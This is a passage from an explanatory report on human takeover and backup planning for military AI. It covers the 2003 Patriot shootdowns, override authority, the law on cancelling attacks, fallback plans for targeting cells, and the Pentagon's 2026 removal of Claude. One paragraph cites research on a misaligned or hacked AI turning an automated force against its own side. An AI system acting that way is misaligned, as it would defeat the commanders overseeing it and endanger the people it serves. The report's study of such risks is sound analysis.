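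A safety pilot can feel the aircraft move and has no remote-link delay. The job is also unusually narrow, since the pilot flies in cleared airspace, knows the test plan and has little to do but watch for trouble. Test flights with a safety pilot are good evidence that a prepared person can supervise AI in a cockpit, but weaker evidence that an operator could do so while also running a battle.

Uncrewed combat aircraft have no seat for a safety pilot, so any takeover depends on a radio link. Two US prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. In February 2026 General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace, and an operator on the ground sent it commands.

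Authority can also move between crews in the air. In December 2025 Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile over Australia. According to Boeing, the crew of an E-7A radar plane took charge of the MQ-28 after take-off and authorised the shot, while a crewed fighter supplied the target data. It is clear who is in charge as long as the links work. If the E-7A lost contact, the fighter's crew might have the best view of the target but no authority over the MQ-28, unless someone had given it to them in advance.

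### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for fighting a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators had few points at which they could influence the system's decisions in automatic mode.

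The first accident happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, when a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

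The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

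*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that this Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and that a person approved the launch, so a human was already making the decision. The crew lacked a second source of information to check the machine against.

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no casualties, according to US Central Command's account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Patriot's crew had reportedly left it in automatic operation while they took cover (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), which would have left nobody in a position to take over.

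After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This added a barrier but left the engagement mode unchanged. The two settings work together like this:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires when an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

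With the launchers on standby, the two modes look equally safe. The difference appears only when someone makes the launchers ready.

That happened on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, who supervised the batteries' engagements, gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

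There was no ballistic missile to hit. Hawley thinks the interceptor switched on its seeker and found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Scharre adds that Army investigators never established why it hit that aircraft. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

If the batteries had also been in semi-automatic mode, the order would have been harmless, because someone would still have had to authorise a launch. But ballistic missiles arrive so fast that Hawley thinks defending against them requires more automation than that mode provides. A simpler fix would have been to require every "ready" order to state the mode, and each battery to read it back before moving a switch.

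After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there was often too little time to ask. In ten days, the force had gone from trusting the automation to being almost unable to use the weapon. No more ballistic missiles came, so the loss of Patriot cover did no harm.

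### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the board found three shortfalls behind the accidents. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. The earlier arithmetic on holding fire implies that, with so many friendly aircraft flying, a system should need strong evidence before it treats anything as hostile.

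The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) also quotes the board's call for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army's inquiry had criticised training that relied on rote drills and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

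Hawley agreed about the training but became more doubtful about human control. By 2017 he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He thought automatic modes were necessary against mass missile attacks, but he wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust them. He also wanted developers to test how people would use a system while they could still change its design.

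His caution seems better supported than the board's general call for more control. People approved the shot at the Tornado and gave the order that led to the F/A-18's loss. More human involvement would have helped only if those people had a better air picture, clearer displays and practice with false tracks. Much had improved by 2017, when crews were training on incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

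### Who may take over, and with what authority?

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and his student Carolyn Sharp argue that armed forces need a defined structure of authority for when a person overrides an autonomous weapon. They give three reasons. People will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, so commanders have to make clear beforehand that people should do so when necessary. Commanders who must answer for a weapon need a way to control it, or at least turn it off. Someone also has to be accountable if the override is a mistake.

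In 1983, a Soviet officer declined to report an apparent American missile launch, although his computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false. He got the right result by going against his instructions, which is a poor model for a procedure. A force that wants officers to make such judgments should tell them in advance that they may.

Neither author specifies in detail who may do what. A workable rule for the drone crew would let anyone call a stop but only a named person restart the attack, because a mistaken restart can kill people, whereas stopping by mistake usually only causes a delay. The rule suits a ship's missile defences less well, since stopping the gun may mean losing the ship. There the commander should name one or two people who can order a halt, and say who replaces them if they lose contact. The commander's orders should also state whether a person who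 takes over inherits the earlier approval to attack.

Jensen and Sharp would hold people responsible for an unjustified override that makes things worse, but not for one that was reasonable in the circumstances and turned out badly. This is fair in principle, but an operator with ten seconds to decide may remember only the threat of punishment and hesitate longer, which is the problem Jensen and Sharp want to overcome. Forces could reduce this risk by explicitly protecting operators who stop a system in good faith, and by reviewing those stops as safety reports unless there is evidence of recklessness.

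Their claim that commanders can't be responsible for an errant weapon they can't turn off is also too broad. A commander who knowingly launches a weapon that nobody can recall can be held responsible for that choice.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The law sometimes requires a person to step in. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

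If a drone crew sees that the software is following a family's van, they have to stop the attack, even if a commander has already approved it. A software fault triggers this duty only when the error becomes apparent to a person, because a machine can't carry a legal duty. A camera may record a school bus, but that doesn't trigger the duty if nobody notices the bus. Displays that alert the operator to signs of civilians therefore affect whether the rule protects them.

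The duty is also limited by what people can physically do. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it said the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Once a missile has no working link, nobody can call off its attack, though people may still have a duty to stop the next missile.

NATO's attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia in April 1999 shows the difference. A passenger train reached the bridge while a guided bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit it. The crew then released a second bomb at the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal estimated that the person guiding the first bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The committee recommended that neither strike be investigated, but its members disagreed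 about whether the second involved recklessness.

The United States, Israel and Iran, the main parties to the 2026 war, have not ratified the protocol, so Article 57 does not bind them as treaty law. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers a similar duty to be customary law, which binds all states, although its version requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. The United States accepts that forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and its law of war manual treats calling off an attack because of new information as one such precaution. In most cases, these rules would all lead to the same result for a drone crew.

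Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing their weapons, though it does not expressly require a weapon to stay recallable after launch. If civilians might enter the area and two munitions would do the job equally well, attackers have good reason to choose the one they can recall.

### Who gets the blame after a late takeover?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the kind of scapegoat that van Diggelen and colleagues warn about. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If operators regularly become scapegoats, giving them a takeover control may mainly protect designers and senior officials from blame.

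The F/A-18 case partly fits this description. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley had described the risks of relying on such automation in a 1992 paper, and one of the investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

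Ding argues that military operators usually staff accident boards and tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. An RCA engineer had pushed in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, sailors had to calculate the rate from successive altitude readings during combat.

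The British inquiry into the Tornado, however, examined the computer's criteria, the firing rules and the planning of air routes as well as the crew's actions. Bad design also doesn't excuse every operator. The F/A-18 investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, although the public summary did not explain how. Before blaming someone who took over late, investigators should establish how much time that person had, whether the display showed the mode clearly, and whether training had covered a similar fault. If these were inadequate, most of the responsibility lies with those who designed, bought or fielded the system.

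In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people are always in control of an autonomous weapon in a broad sense, because they design it, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it. He therefore thinks policy should define the human judgment required throughout the engagement, rather than fixate on whether an operator can take over or what else they can do after activating the weapon. This would require certified operators, clear levels of authority, limits on each mission, and accountability for the commander who authorises it. He also proposes a database of mishaps modelled on the one for aviation safety.

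Like Cummings's certification, this approach puts responsibility on people who had time to think, and it suits a munition that flies beyond radio range. It is also close to existing US policy. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) points out that this policy does not require a person to be able to intervene throughout an attack.

The Patriot accidents only partly support Deveraux's argument. Better decisions before the mission about classification criteria, air routes and communications could well have saved the Tornado. But the F/A-18 was lost because someone who misunderstood the system's mode gave an order during the engagement, and certifying the mission beforehand would not have corrected this. Deveraux treats missile defence as a separate category, in which people and machines work as a team, so his argument applies mainly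 to weapons that leave their operators behind.

When people can still reach a system, commanders need to include the takeover in the mission plan. Deveraux proposes that staffs fill in a checklist before using an autonomous weapon, covering matters such as flight paths and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. For supervised systems, the checklist could also name who may take over and require that person to confirm the mode before making a launcher ready. That requirement might have prompted the tactical director on 2 April 2003 to ask which mode his batteries were in.

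## What backup does a force need when the AI cannot be used at all?

People can take over from an AI system only if it is still usable. It can become unusable because the software crashes, an enemy cuts the network or the government bans the supplier. People then need another way to do the work, and someone has to prepare it in advance.

US forces often plan for such losses with a scheme called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), which they use mostly for communications. A patrol might have a satellite radio as its primary means, a long-range ground radio as its alternate, a mobile phone as its contingency, and a runner with a note for emergencies. The alternate usually does the job about as well as the primary, the contingency does it more slowly, and the emergency means covers only the essentials.

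Each step down also needs a trigger that everyone knows beforehand. If the patrol and its headquarters both switch to the ground radio after missing two scheduled calls, they can regain contact without discussing it first.

### A plan for a targeting cell

The same scheme can work for a targeting cell, the staff section that finds possible targets, checks the evidence and passes them to a commander. In an invented example, a cell's 12 analysts and their AI software check 80 targets on a normal day.

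| Level | People | Data | Equipment | Targets checked per day | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 analysts | Live drone and satellite pictures, central target database | Targeting software using company A's model | 80 | Down for 10 minutes, or more than 1 of 20 test targets wrong |
| Alternate | The same 12 | The same | The same software using company B's model, in another data centre | 50 | Neither model works for 30 minutes |
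| Contingency | 12 analysts and 18 trained people from other sections | Last night's copy of the database, stored pictures | Ordinary mapping software and spreadsheets on a local server | 15 | The server or its power fails |
| Emergency | The same 30, in shifts | Printed target folders, reports by voice | Paper maps, radios | 3 | Staff can't confirm a target from two recent, independent sources |

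The analysts work more slowly at the alternate level because they don't yet know what kinds of mistakes company B's model makes, and so they check more of its work.

Software can keep running while giving wrong answers, so in each shift the analysts test it on 20 sites whose correct labels they already know, including some schools and clinics. If the software's error rate has risen from 1% to 10%, it will fail this test in about 61% of shifts. With three shifts a day, the cell has about a 94% chance of noticing within a day. By then the software may have mislabelled eight real targets, so the test doesn't replace checking each one.

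A slower pace soon creates a backlog. If 80 requests still arrive each day and the cell can handle 15, 195 are waiting after three days. When the software works again it can check 80 a day, which only keeps up with new requests, so the commander has to decide early which requests to drop. Many of the others will be out of date by the time they are checked, because vehicles move.

When the system is restored, someone has to enter the decisions made on paper into the database, or the software may propose a building that the cell ruled out during the outage. The software should also pass the 20-target test before anyone relies on it again.

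Below the emergency level, a force can only postpone the mission or abandon it. The plan should list which missions stop at each level. A strike on an empty barracks can usually wait a week with little harm, but a unit under artillery fire needs whatever help the cell can still give. For a large attack, the commander can set a cancellation time. If the attack is due to begin at 5 a.m. and the cell has not finished checking the enemy's air defences by 1 a.m., the commander postpones it. The order also has to tell units what to do instead, since soldiers who have already crossed a river may be in more danger if the attack stops than if it continues.

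### Why backups fail together

Suppose a force has three ways of doing a job, each available 90% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together only 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

At least one is then available 99.9% of the time, which leaves about nine hours a year with none. Now suppose that one shared cause disables all three 5% of the time. During the other 95%, they fail independently as before:

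0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949

Availability falls to about 94.9%, which leaves almost 19 days a year when none of the three means works. Nearly all of that downtime comes from the shared cause, so making each of the three more reliable hardly helps.

A fourth means helps a lot, but only if the shared cause of failure doesn't affect it. One that is available 90% of the time but vulnerable to the same cause raises overall availability from 94.9% to just 95.0%. A much less reliable one, available 60% of the time but unaffected by that cause, raises it to about 98%. This is the reason to keep paper maps, even though they are worse in almost every other way.

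These figures make the backups look better than they are. A paper method that checks three targets a day counts the same as software that checks 80. The figures are also based on failures being spread evenly over the year, but an enemy who can cause an outage will time it for the morning of an attack.

Recent outages show how many systems a single fault can disrupt. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted many unrelated services for much of a day. Starlink, the satellite network that Ukrainian forces rely on, failed for about two and a half hours in July 2025 because of an internal software fault. Ukraine's drone commander reported that it was down along the entire front, and some units had to operate without video from their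 drones.

A force that uses two AI models can still lose both at once if they depend on the same infrastructure. When the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's Claude, it turned to OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Palantir's 2024 arrangement for offering Claude to US agencies had also used Amazon's cloud. If both models run in the same data centres, a failure there could disable both.

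Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a recent photograph.

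*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) addresses a more extreme version of this problem, in which one hack or one misaligned system could turn a large part of an automated force against its own side. Torges borrows a remedy from the control of nuclear weapons, which is to limit how much of the force any single point can reach and to avoid a weakness common to all of it. For targeting software, that might mean that neighbouring headquarters use different models and don't install updates on the same day. This makes more work, since testers have to examine each model separately and analysts who move between headquarters have to learn a different model's faults.

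The invented cell also has a shared weakness, because all four levels depend on the same target database. The nightly copy and the printed folders both come from it. If the database still lists a school as part of a naval base, as happened in Minab, every level will contain the error, including the printed folders. Planners can find such weaknesses by going through the database, the power supply, the login system and each supplier in turn, and asking which levels would stop or go wrong if it failed.

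### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If a force loses a supplier, every tool built on that supplier's product can stop working at once. The Pentagon faced this in 2026, when it ordered its forces to stop using Claude.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model (an AI system trained on text) publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the automation-bias survey, told the magazine that Claude sat on top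 of existing software and had no connection to weapons. It mainly turned large amounts of data into readable summaries.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but did not want a supplier to have a veto over the department.

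On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Only the second option would guarantee continued access to Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another vendor if it preferred one.

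Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hegseth also barred every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, in an order quoted by Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Claude was running inside Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

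The department kept using Claude. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites *Washington Post* sources who said the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September.

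In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved faster, with a colonel telling Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that his service would use Maven without Claude (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

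In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in early June.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the work was about 90% complete by 10 September and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the Korean news story *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That date was 220 days after Hegseth's order and about a month past the 180-day deadline. 정 attributes the delay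 to the number of systems that contained Claude.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The work around the swap is slow, because staff have to disconnect each integration separately and security officials have to approve the replacement.

Analysts also need time to adjust to a new model. Those who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers needed a second look. Kahn expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias early on, since people would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A test with known targets, like the one in the invented cell, would help analysts learn the new model's faults before they mattered.

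Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Both men have an interest in calling the change a success, and neither gave figures on errors or speed.

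Even if they are right, the department replaced Claude while Claude was still working, so the episode is weak evidence about a sudden loss. If Claude had failed on 28 February, classified users might have had no comparable model for weeks. In PACE terms, the department had a primary but no alternate. Michael conceded this when he called it a mistake to depend on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

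Two courts later disagreed about whether the measures were legal. On 27 August the district court in California held that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although it accepted that the department may choose its own vendors. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a different law.

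Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but the litigation also showed that it could not switch off its deployed model during a battle. The government initially relied on the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on national-security systems, but later backed away from it. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access, can't directly see how the department uses Claude Gov and can't technically enforce its usage policy.

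At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the idea of a "kill switch" and pointed instead to the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Changing vendors does not remove that risk, because all such models are unpredictable. The government's lawyer said there was a real prospect that the company would set "new red lines". A supplier could also decline to provide the next version or a fix for a known fault, and a model that works today would gradually fall behind.

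### Should a supplier be able to switch off military AI?

NSPM-11, which also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

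If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies must also end its contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law permits. They may grant waivers of up to a year, for example for operational needs, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The waivers matter for continuity because ending a contract can remove a tool from the field as effectively as a kill switch.

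The case for the no-disable rule is strong when soldiers depend on the system. If a company could turn off targeting software remotely, its executives could stop an operation they knew little about, and so could a hacker or a foreign government that gained control of the company. A sudden shutdown might also endanger civilians, for instance by removing the display that shows where hospitals are. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the demand for no kill switches and the use of rival vendors as ways to manage dependence on technology that the government does not own.

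The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that under NSPM-11, a company cannot withdraw its model on its own. The worry is that this removes an outside check, since the company may be the first to learn that its model has a dangerous fault or that a customer is using it for something it can't do reliably. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

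A kill switch would be a poor check because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it would have had little basis for deciding when to use one. A supplier can do more good by refusing, before the sale, uses that its tests do not support, and by reporting faults quickly afterward. In that respect, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons resembled a manufacturer's warning that a missile's fuse fails below a certain temperature. The department's best reply is that a contractual ban, unlike a warning, takes the decision away from elected leaders and their officers.

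The rule against disabling systems still lets a company refuse or give warnings before a sale. The termination provision makes this riskier, because a company that insists on limits may lose all its national-security contracts. Horowitz, the other author, asks how the United States benefits from giving up a leading company's talent and technology. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits, so that they don't depend on a company's terms or the executive's own reading of what is lawful. This seems the better solution, because a company's policy can change with its management, and a company that gives in to pressure provides no check.

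If a company finds that an update makes its model mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles, it needs government approval for any fix that materially changes the model. Agencies could name an official who can approve urgent fixes within an hour, and let units return to the previous version in the meantime.

The memorandum prevents companies from cutting off a system, but it also does not address removals ordered by the government, such as Claude's in 2026. Having several vendors would reduce the disruption if that happened again, but it would not help a cell that has lost its power or network. The only backup in that case is people who can work without AI.

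### Keeping people who can work without it

Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. He sells the software, so the figures deserve some caution, but they show what returning to manual planning would involve. The original work took 100 person-weeks, so a team cut to five would need 20 weeks to do it by hand, assuming they still knew how.

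*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), an independent account by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, similarly reported that a US Army corps using Maven could match the targeting output of a 2003 headquarters with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000. Without the software, and with no other change, those 20 people could do about 1% of that work.

There appear to be no public figures on how many targeting posts the US military has cut because of AI. But a force that does cut them cannot restore them in a week, because new analysts need clearances, training and someone experienced to learn from.

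A commander can work out the minimum staff from the slowest pace the mission can tolerate. In the invented cell, 30 people check 15 targets a day by hand, or half a target each. If the mission needs at least 15 a day, the force needs 30 trained people within reach, although only 12 work there on a normal day. The other 18 can have different jobs as long as they practise checking targets by hand. The plan fails if the intelligence and logistics sections lose their AI in the same outage and are counting on the same 18 people.

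Skills are easier to keep than to rebuild. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern about attacks on GPS. A sextant is accurate to a mile or two at best, far worse than GPS, but it doesn't rely on a signal that an enemy can jam. Officers who graduated in the intervening years lacked a skill they would otherwise have passed on.

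Artillery crews have kept more of their manual methods. The US Army's *Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (2016) explains how to use charts and printed tables to calculate where to aim a gun. A battery that practises this can still support the battalion on the forest road after its computer fails, though its first rounds will take longer.

Forces also practise working without their electronics. The US Air Force jammed GPS during its Red Flag exercise in Nevada in January 2018, so that aircrews had to fight without it. In an experiment that officials described in September 2025, the Air Force compared people working by hand with AI that proposed battle plans. The human team produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, though some of the AI's plans were unworkable. Planners can use results like these, rather than guesses, to estimate how fast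 people will work at the contingency level.

However, they cover short tasks. Forces do not seem to have published results from an exercise in which a targeting cell lost its AI for several days, which is when tiredness and the backlog would start to matter. A useful exercise would begin without warning, last 72 hours and include some targets with known errors. The staff could then measure how many targets they checked and how many of the errors they caught.

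Everyday habits may work against such practice. One US official told Vincent that he required his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, so that they would learn the skill. That makes sense for people who are new to the tools. But a unit that kept this rule for years would need a second one, such as doing one product in ten entirely by hand. Otherwise, its contingency plan would depend on people who had not done the work unaided since training.

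## When may an operator lawfully decline to deploy a system?

A force that has kept people who can do the work by hand can decline to use an AI system without giving up the mission. But an individual operator may not be free to make that choice. Soldiers have to obey lawful orders, so whether an operator can refuse depends mostly on the reason.

People who speak of a "right to decline" may have any of four situations in mind, and the law treats them differently.

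| Reason for declining | Operator's position |
|---|---|
| The orders leave the choice to the operator | May decline, and doing so is not disobedience |
| The mission lies outside the approved conditions of use | Should object; has a reasonable defence for refusing if the breach is clear, but takes a risk |
| The attack would be unlawful | Must refuse if this is clear; should raise the problem if it is doubtful |
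| The operator distrusts the system | May object, but normally has to obey |

Distrust often leads an operator to one of the other reasons to decline. For example, an operator who is uneasy about a munition may ask questions and learn that nobody tested it in snow.

### Which orders are binding?

In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Article 90 makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a superior commissioned officer's lawful command. Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders and regulations, as well as dereliction of duty. Both articles require obedience only to lawful orders, so an operator who refuses an unlawful one has a complete defence.

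It is hard to know in advance which orders a court will consider unlawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which implements the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and such an order is "disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In other cases a military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful, and a subordinate who sincerely but wrongly believed it was unlawful generally has no defence.

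An operator who obeys an order to deploy has more legal protection than one who refuses. US military law allows a defence of superior orders unless the person knew that the order was unlawful or anyone of ordinary sense would have known. If an order is unlawful but not obviously so, an operator who carries it out will probably have a defence, while one who refuses depends on the judge agreeing that it was unlawful. This gives operators a strong incentive to obey when in doubt.

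Asking a question about an order is not disobedience, but an operator can't use questions to stall one that requires immediate action. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, orders should not be read as implicitly authorising a violation when another reading is reasonably available, so operators have a good reason to ask.

Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to disobey a lawful command intentionally or recklessly. The command must be lawful, as in the United States, but a personal objection does not make it unlawful. In 2011 the Court Martial Appeal Court held that a Navy medic's moral objection to the war in Afghanistan did not excuse his refusal to train with a rifle.

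German law treats a superior's authority to give an order separately from a soldier's duty to obey it. Section 10 of the Soldiers Act allows superiors to give orders only for official purposes and within international law, statutes and service regulations. Under section 11, soldiers may disregard an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, and they must not obey one that would make them commit a crime. If they obey it anyway, they are culpable only if they recognise the crime or it is obvious from what they know.

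### When the operator has a choice

If the battalion commander orders a crew to stop the armoured column with either the loitering munition or artillery, whichever they think best, a crew that chooses artillery has obeyed. A crew also obeys by not launching if its orders require it to identify the vehicles first and the picture is too grainy to do so. But an order to "launch when ready" lets the crew decide when to launch, not whether to.

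Operators can also misuse their discretion. If a crew lets the column pass because it neglected to read a warning message, a US court could treat this as dereliction of duty under Article 92.

A commander who wants operators to be able to decline can write that permission into the mission order. For example, the order might tell the crew to switch to artillery if the software's label doesn't match what they see on the screen. This requires no change in the law, and everyone knows beforehand what will happen if the crew declines.

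### When the mission is outside the approved conditions

Section 2.12 of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in line with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. Commanders must also prevent forces from using or modifying a weapon that was exempt from senior review in a way that would have required review, unless it gets specific approval. This matters in practice because, as Just Security notes, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. If such a weapon has never passed senior review, an order to let it pick its own targets in an attack would breach the directive.

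Operators themselves have a duty to follow weapon system safety rules. The Department of Defense defines these rules as guidance from a competent authority on hazards that pose a significant risk of mishap, such as accidental death or damage to equipment. A separate joint safety review examines every munition that US services could use in joint operations. Hall (2017) explains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that this work informs operational planning, rules of engagement and the tasks that commanders assign. The operator may therefore know an approved condition only as a checklist item.

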